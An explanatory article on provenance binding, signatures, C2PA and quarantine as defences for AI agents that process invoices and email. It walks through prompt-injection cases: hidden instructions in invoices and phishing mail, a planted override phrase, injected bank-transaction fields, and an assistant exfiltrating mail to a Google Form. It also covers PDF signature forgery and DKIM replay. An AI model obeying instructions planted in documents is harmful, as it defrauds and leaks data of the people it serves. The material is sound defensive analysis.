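# Provenance binding and quarantine of unverified documents in AI-driven workflows

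## How documents reach AI agents, and how attackers use them

Provenance binding and quarantine are two safeguards for organisations that let software act on documents. Provenance is the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since. Binding links the document to that record so that altering either one detectably breaks the link. Quarantine means storing a document without letting it influence answers or actions, except under stated restrictions. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Courts have long logged who handled a piece of evidence, and mail filters held back suspicious attachments well before anyone connected a chatbot to an inbox.

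AI agents have given provenance binding and quarantine a new use. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses steps and carries them out through other software. Organisations now connect agents to mailboxes, file stores and payment systems. A clerk who gets an odd invoice may ring the supplier before paying it, but an agent may prepare the payment within seconds, without anyone opening the email.

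### One invoice, from inbox to payment

The running example is an agent in a company's accounts-payable department, the office that pays suppliers. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and prepares a payment. Companies already do something similar. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, describes assistants that extract the supplier and the amount from invoices and pass them on to schedule payments. It adds that employees cannot guarantee that they will check invoice details at scale, so a bad invoice can lead to a fraudulent transfer.

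The invoice usually arrives by email, but a supplier may also upload it to a portal. Some agents also crawl, meaning that they fetch web pages by themselves. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, web pages, shared documents and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub as places where an outsider can put text that an agent will later read. Criminals already exploit crawling. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

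An attacker can reach an AI agent through a single field in a record. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the Dutch bank Bunq that needed only a €0.02 transfer. The sender wrote an instruction for the bank's assistant in the description field. When the customer later asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the instruction along with the record and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Tracking provenance only for whole files could miss this attack, because the transaction record was genuine and came from the bank's own systems, but a stranger had written one of its fields.

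After a document arrives, software usually extracts its text and passes that text to the model. A PDF or formatted email is a set of instructions for drawing a page. A person sees the drawn page, while the agent works from the extracted text. The two can differ because a file can contain text that never shows on the page.

The text may go straight to the model or into a store for later. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software splits stored documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, so the model can use them in its answer. Our agent might fetch a supplier's contract this way to compare the agreed price with the price on the invoice. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that this insertion happens automatically, and that an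 agent's stored memory can carry instructions as well as facts. A file that someone uploaded in March can therefore affect a payment in June without anyone choosing to open it then.

The model then reads its context, a single run of text that holds the company's standing instructions, the current request and the invoice. Ordinary software keeps code and data strictly apart. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* identifies the root problem as the lack of an enforced boundary between them in an agent's context. This makes possible indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model obeys, as an instruction, text that it was meant to read as data. A person who knows who their employer is would see no authority in an invoice line that directs the reader to use another bank account, but a model may take it as another order from the company.

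How often the attack succeeds depends heavily on the model and the test. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews an early benchmark that ran 1,054 test cases against 30 agents equipped with tools. About one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, and more succeeded when the attacker reinforced the wording. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this rate is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The review also concludes that training models to rank trusted instructions above other text reduces the risk without removing it, and that the studies as a whole support partial risk reduction rather than a general solution. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* also states that no complete technical fix exists, although the company sells protection and has reason to claim more.

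The last stage is the tool call, a structured request from the model to other software. For the accounts-payable agent, it might be a request to prepare a payment, with a payee, an account number and an amount filled in. At this stage, text the agent has read can lead to a payment. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare the whole chain to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine operations. The agent translates a person's wishes into operations, and in an attack, someone else causes it to mistranslate them.

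An AI agent can cause harm without a tool that looks dangerous. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* relays a case in which a user of the email product Superhuman AI asked for a summary of recent mail. An injection in one untrusted email led the assistant to send material from dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The assistant could do this because a rule let the product load images from a Google address. The address in an image request can carry text, and Google Forms stores text it receives that way. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

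### Hashes and signatures

Most methods of provenance binding rest on two tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The SHA-256 function, for instance, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a bank account number in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the buyer has the correct hash of an invoice from a reliable source, they can compare it with the hash of the file they received to check whether the files are the same.

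A hash doesn't identify who produced a document, so an attacker who can replace both the invoice and the hash on record will pass the comparison. A hash is also computed from the file's bytes, so saving a PDF again in another program can change its hash even when the page looks exactly the same.

A digital signature adds the missing name, or at least a key. The supplier holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. From the file and the secret key, software computes a value, the signature, that nobody without the secret key can produce. Anyone can then run a check:

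Verify(public key, file, signature) = yes or no

A "yes" from the signature check means that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. The recipient needs other evidence to tell whether the key belongs to the supplier, whether a thief has copied it, and whether the invoice is correct.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed records called mandates set out what a payment agent is authorized to buy. The attacks manipulate the agent's reasoning before the mandate is signed, without breaking the cryptography. In one attack, instructions planted in product descriptions change how the agent ranks the products. The resulting mandate is cryptographically valid but does not match what the user wanted. The same could happen with the accounts-payable agent if a bad invoice determines the contents of a payment instruction before the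 company signs it. The bank could then receive a fraudulent instruction with a valid signature.

### False origin, false contents, hidden instructions

An attacker can lie about who sent the invoice, lie about what the buyer owes, or address the agent directly. Each of these attacks needs its own defense, although one email can combine them.

A spoofed document is one with a false origin. Microsoft (2026) described an invoice-fraud campaign of over a million emails in early August. The senders posed as the chief executives of the target companies and asked accounts-payable departments to transfer nearly $50,000 by bank. To support the request, they attached a fabricated invoice and a forwarded conversation between the supposed chief executive and ServiceNow, a business-software company they also impersonated. Several signs suggested that the attackers had used generative AI to write the templates.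 Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reported that about 88% of the targets were American.

This fraud works on both people and agents, and it doesn't require manipulating the model. The invoice can be tidy and consistent, with a plausible product and price. The effective defense is to check whether ServiceNow issued the file and whether the chief executive sent the message. The forwarded thread deserves particular suspicion because the attacker typed it to fake a custody path, which is the sequence of people and systems that held, forwarded or changed a document after it was issued.

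An email's contents can be false even when its sender is genuine. A supplier may inflate a bill, or a thief inside the supplier's real mailbox may change the account number. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks to test defences, shows how little such an invoice resembles a classic injection. It tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. Against an older, fixed attack, PIGuard removed nearly everything, leaving the agent nothing to act on. The benchmark then generated a bill for a verification fee of 0.01, with a payee account and a notice that the payment destination had changed, but no sentence that read as an explicit command. PIGuard left the bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the matter settled.

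The sum was trivial and the setting artificial, but the same method could be used unchanged on a larger bill. Honest suppliers also send notices of new bank details, so a filter strict enough to stop every such notice would stop a good deal of real business.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with two cases. In the first, a user asks an agent to check a refund and move that amount into savings, but planted text containing "IGNORE PREVIOUS COMMANDS" makes it pay a bill instead. In the second, the user wants to split the cost of a team dinner, and the attacker has added a false "Correction" to the recorded total. The agent picks the right tool and recipient but computes half of the wrong number, so anyone monitoring only which actions it took would notice nothing wrong.

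Could a better model see through false contents? Only up to a point, and a condition that Qu and colleagues propose helps to locate it. They call the condition judgment integrity and write it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the untrusted document, δ is extra material that an attacker works into it, and J is the agent's decision. The equation has to hold for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Praise for the supplier's reliability should not make the agent approve an invoice it would otherwise reject. An account number is another thing altogether. It is precisely what the agent has to take from the invoice, so a changed number falls outside the condition, and an agent that satisfied the equation perfectly could still pay the thief. To catch the change, the buyer needs evidence from somewhere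 other than the invoice, such as the account on file or a call to a telephone number that it already had.

The third danger, hidden instructions, is peculiar to AI. In the *A2AS* scenario, a legitimate-looking invoice carries a concealed instruction that makes the assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports similar cases from the security company Barracuda. In one, an invoice email contained a hidden block meant to make a summarising assistant add a false priority action, a change to a vendor's payment details. In another, a résumé contained hidden text asking a screening tool for a score of 10 out of 10. Attackers hid such text in comments in the email's code, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters.

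Barracuda also analyzed an email aimed at both people and AI assistants. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and hidden text that could lead an AI assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were the same public-sector mailbox, and the message carried a trusted spam score, so reputation-based filters had little basis for flagging it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

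Checking a document's origin is a weak defense against hidden instructions. It may stop a stranger's email, but in the Bunq test the injected line was inside a record that really did come from the bank. It helps more to remove text that a person could not see and to design the agent so that words in a document cannot trigger an action. Those measures do nothing about the legitimate-looking bill with the wrong account. Documents with hidden instructions and bills like this are both called poisoned documents, because someone crafted or altered their contents to make an AI system answer or act wrongly, but they need different defenses.

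### The invoice fraud of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign that used all three methods in one message. The company published its analysis, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, on 26 October. Trent (2026) describes the details in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, a commentary on Sublime's findings.

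The visible part of the emails was ordinary fraud. They went mostly to financial controllers, the managers in charge of a company's accounts. The senders posed as co-founders or chief executives of the recipient's firm and included invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The emails mentioned a 10% discount that was about to expire. Fake replies below the message made it look like part of an ongoing conversation.

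The invisible part was a single instruction to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address at the recipient's own company. The attackers had shrunk the text to nothing, coloured it white and spelled it in special characters that mail programs do not display. Microsoft (2026) found attackers in a separate phishing campaign using the same characters to split words such as "funding" so that mail filters would miss them. The forwarding address began with "ap.confirm+", followed by a variation on the controller's username. Many mail systems ignore anything between the plus sign and the @, so the message would reach an "ap.confirm" mailbox if the company had one. The attackers were apparently guessing that the company had an accounts-payable inbox by that name.

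The request was modest and probably shrewd, since the text contained nothing about payments or passwords and such an agent might forward invoices all day. If an agent had complied, the accounts-payable inbox would have received the invoice from the financial controller's real mailbox. After that single internal forward, a check of only the last email's sender would have found a genuine sender and missed the invoice's false origin.

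Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. The attackers wanted the invoice forwarded, but none of these responses did that. The tests show that models differ in how they handle invisible text, but not whether any company's agent forwarded the invoice or how much money, if any, the campaign made.

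In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing in real email tried to make AI security tools pass a malicious message as harmless. (Sublime calls only these injections "indirect", while researchers use the word for any instruction that arrives inside data.) By October, attackers had shifted to writing injections for agents that act. Barracuda had published its example of the altered vendor details two weeks before Sublime saw this campaign, so the campaign was not the first of its kind. Both companies sell email security and see only their own customers' mail, so their reports are good evidence that the attacks exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

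### The argument for provenance and quarantine

Suppose the company protects its agent with provenance binding and quarantine. It reasons that an invoice that passes the checks on its origin and custody path is what a known supplier really sent, so the agent can act on it. An invoice that fails goes into quarantine, where it cannot trigger a payment. The company concludes that poisoned and spoofed documents do no harm in either case.

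Spelled out, the argument needs seven premises.

1. A passed origin check means that the named source issued the document. The premise fails if an attacker has the supplier's signing key, or if the check covers only the email's domain and the attacker has registered one that looks like it.
2. The recorded path is the real one. If an invoice came through a hijacked mailbox or a careless forwarding agent, the record has to show it.
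3. The model reads the text that the organisation verified. A valid signature on a PDF is little comfort if the extracted text contains lines that no person saw.
4. The organisation holds everything that it has not verified. One unguarded route, such as a shared folder that the agent also searches, is enough to break this.
5. A held document cannot trigger actions when an agent reads it. Somebody, or some program, usually has to look at a held invoice to decide what to do with it.
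6. Labels survive processing. An integrity label is a mark on a piece of data saying whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and it must still be there after the agent has summarised the invoice or stored a note about it.
7. Genuine sources send true contents. The supplier's real invoice has to state the real debt and the real account.

If all seven premises hold, the conclusion follows, provided that the seventh is read broadly. Premises 4 to 6 restrict how the agent uses documents that the company has not verified. Nothing in the argument restricts how it uses a verified invoice, because verification entitles the agent to act on it. "True contents" must therefore also mean contents free of planted instructions, including any that a third party wrote into one field of an otherwise accurate record. The buyer can test its own signature checks, extraction software and quarantine,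 but it has far less control over who can write in its suppliers' files.

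## Binding a document to its origin

The company's argument starts from the premise that an invoice that passes the origin check came from the source it names. For that to be true, the check must link the file to a signing key, and the key to a supplier the buyer already knows. Binding takes several forms, but the underlying steps are much the same.

### How the check works

Suppose that a fictional supplier, Harrow Pumps, emails an invoice to the company.

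1. Harrow's software computes the hash of the finished invoice.
2. The software writes a short claim about the source, for instance that Harrow Pumps issued invoice 4471 on 3 December. It puts the hash into the claim and signs the claim with Harrow's secret key. It need not sign the whole file, because the hash already stands for it.
3. Harrow encloses a certificate, which links the key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants' identities, signs a statement that this public key belongs to Harrow Pumps. Another authority may vouch for that one, and the chain ends at an authority that the buyer's software already trusts.
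4. The buyer's software hashes the file it received and compares the result with the hash in the claim. It checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the trusted authority, and makes sure that Harrow's certificate has not expired and that nobody has revoked it, meaning withdrawn it early. Then it compares the name on the certificate with the supplier in the buyer's own records.

In symbols, with H as the hash function, Harrow computes

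h = H(invoice)
c = (h, "Harrow Pumps", "invoice 4471", date)
s = Sign(secret key, c)

The buyer accepts the file only if H(received file) = h, Verify(public key, c, s) = yes, and the public key is Harrow's. The table shows the results of these three tests when an attacker tries to redirect the payment to another account.

| What arrives | Hash matches the claim | Signature on the claim is valid | Key is Harrow's |
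|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine invoice | yes | yes | yes |
| The invoice with one digit of the account number changed | no | yes | yes |
| The same, with the hash in the claim updated to match | yes | no | yes |
| The same, with the claim signed by the attacker's own key | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with the claim signed by a stolen copy of Harrow's key | yes | yes | yes |

Each time the attacker fixes a flaw, the failure moves one column to the right. With the stolen key, every check passes even though Harrow did not issue the document, so the premise is false. Revocation is the remedy, but it helps only after Harrow has noticed the theft and told the authority.

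If an attacker signs a document using a certificate they issued themselves, the certificate chain never reaches a trusted authority. *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019) describes how the PDF viewer Adobe Acrobat marks this case with a yellow icon, a modified file with a red one and a valid, trusted signature with a green one. An agent's software has no such icon, and a developer who uses a signature library to check only whether the signature is valid may end up treating an untrusted signature as a trusted one.

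The attacker could also register a company called Harrow Pumps Services and obtain a valid certificate in that name, which would turn the icon green. Only a comparison with the buyer's supplier records would expose the fraud, and a general-purpose signature checker doesn't have those records. The buyer therefore needs to obtain Harrow's certificate over a channel it already trusts and store it when it first sets up the account, just as it should with the bank details. PDF viewers support this by letting a company replace the built-in list of trusted certificates with its own, as Mladenov and colleagues note.

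### A hash manifest kept by the buyer

The simplest form of binding is a manifest, here a table that lists each file's hash and source. The buyer keeps the manifest and looks up every file in it before the agent uses that file. This works with any file format, including those used for scans, spreadsheets and contracts, and leaves the files unchanged.

What a hash match proves depends on where the hash came from. If Harrow lists the hashes of its invoices on a portal that only Harrow can write to, a match is evidence that the invoice came from Harrow, and is about as reliable as the portal's login. If the buyer's mail system computes the hash on arrival, a match shows only that the file has not changed since then, so a forged invoice will match too. This weaker check is still useful for detecting later changes. When the agent fetches a contract in June, it can use the manifest to confirm that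 this is the file the legal department approved in March.

The Python Package Index, a public store of software, publishes file hashes together with signed statements of where the files came from. Its page for Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a small library, gives the SHA-256 hash of each download. An accompanying statement repeats the hash and identifies the code repository and the automated workflow that published the file. A supplier's portal could do the same for invoices.

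The agent should not have write access to the manifest, because an attacker who manipulates the agent could then approve a forgery. A genuine file may fail the lookup if someone has resaved it, and a new invoice has no entry until its source supplies one. The method therefore suits contracts and price lists, which rarely change, better than new invoices that arrive every day.

### Signatures inside a PDF

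A PDF's digital signature is stored inside the file. The format has supported digital signatures since 1999, and Mladenov and colleagues name Amazon, Decathlon and Sixt among the companies that sign invoices this way. They distinguish digital signatures from "electronic signatures" that are just a picture of someone's handwriting. A picture offers no cryptographic protection, and anyone can copy it onto another page.

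To sign a PDF, software appends a signature object to the file. The object holds the signature value, the certificates and four numbers, [a b c d]. These numbers mark two stretches of the file, b bytes starting at position a and d bytes starting at position c. The signature covers both stretches but not the gap between them, which contains the signature value, because a signature cannot cover itself.

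Programs can still add to a PDF after someone has signed it. An editor can save a change by appending new objects that replace old ones on the page, leaving every earlier byte in place. Ordinary comments work this way. The signed bytes still match even though the reader now sees something different, so the PDF viewer has to detect the addition and warn the reader.

Mladenov and colleagues devised three kinds of attack on signed PDFs and tested them on 22 desktop viewers. They started from a validly signed PDF and had no access to the signer's secret key.

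- In an incremental saving attack, they appended new content but emptied, falsified or left out the index that normally announces an update. Vulnerable viewers missed the update when checking the signature, yet still displayed the new content. This worked on 11 viewers.
- In a signature wrapping attack, they changed the four numbers so that a signed stretch moved to another place in the file, and put new content where it had been. This worked on 17 viewers.
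- In a universal signature forgery, they removed or corrupted information that the viewer needs for the check. Four viewers then skipped the check and reported success. One was Adobe Acrobat Reader DC, where deleting the entry with the four numbers was enough.

At least one attack worked on 21 of the 22 viewers, all except a Linux version of Adobe Reader from 2013. Acrobat reported that a signed Amazon invoice had not been modified since signing, even though its contents had been altered. The attacks also worked on six of eight online validation services. Those results are more relevant to AI agents, because such a service returns a verdict without showing anyone the page, as an automated check in an invoice system would.

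The team reported the flaws together with the German government's computer emergency team and helped the vendors fix them. Most vendors did so promptly, according to *Shadow Attacks* (2020), a later post by the same researchers. The PDF Association, an industry body, traced universal signature forgery to software that tolerates errors. A program that cannot read a signature properly should treat it as missing or invalid, but some programs did not.

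Vendors only partly fixed incremental saving attacks. They patched their viewers to classify appended objects as dangerous or harmless, which works only when the attacker appends something classified as dangerous. *Shadow Attacks* tests the patched viewers against a stronger attacker, who can plant content in the file before the victim signs it. In an example from the project's website, *Attacks on PDF Signatures*, the attacker hides the words "You are fired!" behind a full-page picture that promises a reward for signing, then makes the picture disappear after the victim has signed. Many viewers warn about new visible content, but they usually do not warn when content disappears.

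A stranger cannot plant anything in an invoice that Harrow both writes and signs. Contracts are more exposed because one party often drafts what the other signs. The agent may later rely on a contract to decide whether a price is right.

These tests are several years old and do not measure how today's viewers perform, but they show where an automated check is likely to go wrong. iText's *Investigating PDF Shadow Attacks* states that iText 7, a library that developers build into their own software, is not guaranteed to analyse changes appended after signing. The company considers this expected behaviour and leaves the extra checks to those developers. Accounts-payable software that treats "signature valid" as "page unchanged" can therefore miss such changes. Accepting a PDF only if the signed byte ranges cover the entire file apart from the signature value, and holding all others, would close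 most of this gap. However, this rule would also hold legitimate contracts to which a second signature or later certificate data had been added.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, maintains an open standard for Content Credentials, provenance records that can travel with a file. The current version of the standard is 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026). The details below mostly follow the version 2.3 specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (January 2026).

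A Content Credential is a signed manifest with three parts. Assertions are single statements about the file, for example that a certain program created it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the claim signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, it no longer matches its hash, and any change to the claim makes the signature invalid. A standard manifest must contain an assertion about actions such as creating or editing, and another that holds a hard binding.

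A hard binding is a cryptographic hash of the file or of parts of it, so it fails if one digit in Harrow's invoice changes. The hash must exclude some bytes, most importantly the manifest itself. C2PA makes the signing software responsible for choosing exclusions that an attacker cannot exploit to change the file's meaning.

A soft binding is either a fingerprint, which software computes from the visible or audible content, or an invisible watermark within that content. It can still match after someone rescales or re-encodes the file, and if the file has lost its manifest, it can lead to a copy in an online repository. C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one because fingerprints also match near duplicates. If someone forges an invoice by altering one digit, a search by fingerprint might well lead from the forgery to Harrow's genuine manifest.

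C2PA then grades manifests. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has an intact signature and a certificate that was in date. A trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on a trust list. Since version 2.0, of January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software, not to people or suppliers, so a trusted result on Harrow's invoice doesn't show the buyer that Harrow signed it. It may mean that a recognised PDF program signed it, and a fraudster can use the same program.

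Two additions can help identify the supplier. C2PA lets the receiver add authorities to the trust list and keep a private "address book" of certificates it trusts because of a relationship outside the file. Harrow's certificate belongs in the address book. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, lets a named person or organisation add an assertion that proves control of a digital identity and states their role in making the file.

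If the software skips a revocation check, or cannot complete it because the server is unreachable, the specification classes the result as information and not as a failure. A manifest can therefore count as valid even though nobody has confirmed that the key is still good. For a payment of any size, it would be safer to hold the invoice until the check succeeds.

Old contracts raise a related problem because certificates expire. A trusted time-stamp, signed by an independent service, shows that the manifest existed at a given moment, so the buyer can confirm that the certificate was valid then. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires (C2PA, 2025).

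Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification already covered PDF, Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files. In a PDF, the manifest is an embedded file, and the signer can add an ordinary PDF signature over the whole document, including the manifest. The signing software must reserve space for the PDF signature in advance and exclude it from the hard binding, or adding it would invalidate the C2PA signature. For formats that cannot hold a manifest, such as XML, C2PA allows the manifest to be stored in an external repository.

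Plain text is harder to bind to its origin. Version 2.3 introduced a method that writes the manifest into the text as a run of invisible characters, and version 2.4 also offers a labelled block in a comment or a link in a web page, as Encypher documents. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background note for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the invisible method breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. The method also conflicts with a defence against hidden instructions. A company that strips all invisible characters from incoming text, to stop attacks like the one of October 2026, will remove the manifest too, so it has to verify the manifest before it strips them.

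### Five claims that a valid signature does not settle together

A green tick on an invoice invites people to believe several things at once. Each of them needs its own evidence.

- *The file is unaltered.* A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same as when someone recorded the hash. Earlier changes leave no mark on it.
- *This key signed it.* A valid signature shows this much, and a certificate gives the key a name.
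- *This person wrote it.* People sign what others have drafted, and software signs on behalf of whoever is using it. Authorship needs a further statement, such as an identity assertion, and the buyer then has to decide whether to believe it.
- *The signer was entitled to issue it.* A warehouse manager at Harrow may hold a genuine company certificate and have no authority to send bills or change bank details. The buyer can learn this only from Harrow or from its own contract with Harrow, and an insider with a valid key can exploit the gap.
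- *Its contents are true.* Harrow may have delivered nine pumps and billed for ten.

An unaltered file can contain false statements, and an altered file can be accurate. If Harrow's accountant corrects a typing error after signing, the correction alters the file but makes its contents more accurate. C2PA draws part of this distinction when it states that Content Credentials show only whether provenance data is well-formed, untampered, valid and trusted, not whether it is true.

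The first hard case is a stripped credential. Harrow attaches a Content Credential to a PDF, and a supplier portal drops it when exporting the file again. The words are still Harrow's and may all be true, but the buyer can no longer show that the file is unaltered or which key signed it. A soft binding might recover the manifest from a repository, but the hard binding inside the manifest would not match the new export. The buyer would learn that an original exists, but not whether this copy agrees with it. The sensible step is to ask Harrow for the original file, since paying on the strength of the recovered manifest would repeat the fingerprint mistake.

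In a scan of a signed paper, the visible ink signature is separate from any digital signature that software can check. Suppose Harrow's director signs an invoice in ink, a clerk scans it, and the scanning software adds its own digital signature. The buyer can then verify that the scanner's key signed the scan and that the scan has not changed since it was made, but not that the director signed the invoice. Somebody could have pasted the ink signature onto another invoice before scanning, and the check would still pass. The ink may be decent evidence that the director approved the invoice, but a person has to assess it, for instance by ringing Harrow. If the director had instead signed the PDF digitally and the clerk had printed and scanned it, the scan would not contain the director's digital signature.

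The most dangerous of these cases is a signed file that contains text from elsewhere. A thief emails "updated payment details" to Harrow's clerk, who pastes them into the invoice and signs it with Harrow's key. The clerk was entitled to issue invoices, and the file has not been altered since it was signed. Premise 1 still holds because Harrow did issue the document, but the payment details are false and the buyer pays the thief.

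Content Credentials can record some of this history. C2PA calls a source file an ingredient, and software that places one file inside another can record the ingredient in the manifest, along with the result of checking its credentials. An assertion can also point to a range of text within a page. These records depend on the editing software keeping track, and a few words copied from an email may leave no entry. C2PA defines a code to mark a list of actions as incomplete. It attributes to the signer only the assertions the signer created, not those the software gathered from other sources, so a reader of a valid manifest still has to check which kind each assertion is.

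### When there is no provenance

An invoice with no signature and no credential is usually an ordinary invoice. According to C2PA, a file may lack Content Credentials because the tool that made it never attached any or because they were lost during handling. Taking a screenshot or exporting the file through a program that drops metadata is enough to lose them.

How strongly a missing signature suggests forgery depends on how often the supplier signs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 invoices are forged, that no forgery carries a valid supplier's signature, and that a fifth of the genuine invoices do. Then 801 invoices lack a valid signature, and 5 of them, or 0.6%, are forged, which is barely above the 0.5% rate among all invoices. If all 1,000 invoices instead bear the name of a supplier that signs 99% of its invoices, about 15 lack a valid signature and a third of those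 are forged, a rate high enough to justify calling the supplier. The buyer should therefore record which suppliers sign and judge a missing signature against that record.

A workflow should treat a missing credential at least as strictly as a broken one. If a company rejected invoices with broken signatures but paid unsigned ones, an attacker could alter a signed invoice and get it paid by removing the signature.

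No one appears to have published the share of business documents that carry any provenance, and the available figures count other things. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. These figures measure the supply of tools, and one product may sign millions of files or hardly any. For PDFs, Mladenov and colleagues cite Adobe's figure of 8 billion signatures processed by its signing service in 2017, which includes both cryptographic and electronic signatures. They also cite an Adobe executive's estimate that about 2.5 trillion PDFs had been created since 2015. Dividing one number by the other would not give a reliable share, because they cover different periods and other companies also sign documents. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that most PDFs carried a signature.

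Signing practices vary widely by sender. Every government authority in Austria signs its documents digitally, according to the same paper, while a small supplier may never have bought a certificate. A company that released only signed invoices to its agent would probably hold back much of its legitimate mail. It needs other evidence for unsigned documents. Some of that evidence comes from the message's route, because the mail servers that relayed it may have added their own signatures.

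## Recording the path a document took

A valid signature from Harrow Pumps shows which key signed an invoice, but not how the file reached the buyer. The company's second premise is that the recorded path must be the one the file actually took.

### Custody and origin

When police seize a knife, they seal it in a numbered bag and write down the time and place. Everyone who later takes the bag signs for it, up to the day of the trial. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody. It shows whether anyone could have tampered with the knife after it was seized, which the knife's origin can't show. Even if the knife came from the defendant's kitchen, someone could have put the blood on it later if it lay in an unlocked office for two nights.

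A document's origin is whoever issued it, and its custody path is everyone who held, forwarded or changed it afterwards. Either can be trustworthy when the other is not. An unknown person may have handled a genuine invoice from Harrow, and a forgery may have a complete and accurate log from the time it reached the buyer's mail server.

Unlike physical objects, documents are easy to copy. Harrow's invoice can sit untouched in one customer's archive while an identical copy, with the same valid signature, goes to a company Harrow has never dealt with. A document's custody record therefore has to track one particular copy, and it should also name the sender's intended recipient.

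### A genuine invoice sent to strangers

Scammers already exploit copying by resending real messages from Apple and PayPal, as Kaseya's *DKIM replay attacks exposed* describes. In the Apple case, the attacker opened an Apple account, typed an instruction to call a phone number "to cancel" into the account-name field, and then subscribed to an app. Apple's system emailed the attacker a confirmation that greeted the customer by this "name" and carried Apple's valid signature. The attacker resent the message, unaltered, to a list of victims. Anyone who called the number risked giving payment details to a scammer.

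In the PayPal case, the attacker entered the scam text as the seller's name on an invoice or dispute notice. Resending a signed message to people the signer never meant it for is called a replay attack. Kaseya sells email filtering and doesn't say how many messages there were, so its report shows that the method works but not how common it is. The finding dates from February 2026 or earlier, since KnowBe4's *Warning* (2026) relayed it that month.

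Premise 1 holds in both cases, since Apple and PayPal did issue the messages. The scam needed a field that a stranger could write in and a way to get the message to people it wasn't meant for. If a thief forwarded a genuine Harrow invoice to another company, the worst likely result would be that the company paid Harrow by mistake, and the thief would gain nothing. Replay is therefore most dangerous with services that let their users write part of the invoice.

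### Why the usual checks pass

An email has two sets of addresses. The visible From and To lines are part of the message. Mail servers deliver the message using a separate set, called the envelope, which holds a sender address and one or more recipient addresses. The two sets can differ, which is how a blind copy reaches someone not listed in the message.

Receiving servers commonly run three checks. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks whether the delivering server is on a list approved by the envelope sender's domain (the part of the address after the @). DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), published in 2007, has the sending domain sign the body and some header lines, such as From and Subject. The receiver checks the signature with a public key fetched from the domain's public records. The third check, DMARC, passes if either SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the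 visible From line.

DKIM's signature doesn't cover the envelope. When the attacker resent Apple's message, SPF failed because the attacker's server was not on Apple's list. But the signed content had not changed, so DKIM passed, and so DMARC did too.

A receiver cannot simply reject every resent message, because replays are hard to tell from legitimate forwarding (Robinson and Gondwana, 2023, *DKIM Replay Problem Statement*). Blind copies make this harder. A person can legitimately receive a validly signed email even if nothing in the signed part shows that the sender intended it for them (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025, *DKIM2*).

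Kaseya advises people to compare the To line with the actual recipient. If applied to all mail, this check would also flag blind copies and mailing-list messages. It is probably practical for an accounts-payable mailbox, because suppliers normally address invoices to that mailbox directly and a short delay to an occasional blind copy does little harm.

### An invoice through a mailing list

Suppose the customer belongs to a buying co-operative, a group of firms that purchase together. Harrow emails invoice 4471 to the co-op's mailing list. The list's software adds "[Invoices]" to the subject line and a two-line footer to the body, then forwards the message to the customer's accounts-payable address.

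The co-op receives Harrow's invoice with a valid DKIM signature, then breaks the signature by adding the footer. The customer's server computes a different hash, so the honest invoice fails DKIM, even though the replayed scam passes. SPF can pass only for the co-op's domain, which doesn't match Harrow's name in the From line, so DMARC fails too. The customer would get the same result if the co-op had replaced Harrow's account number.

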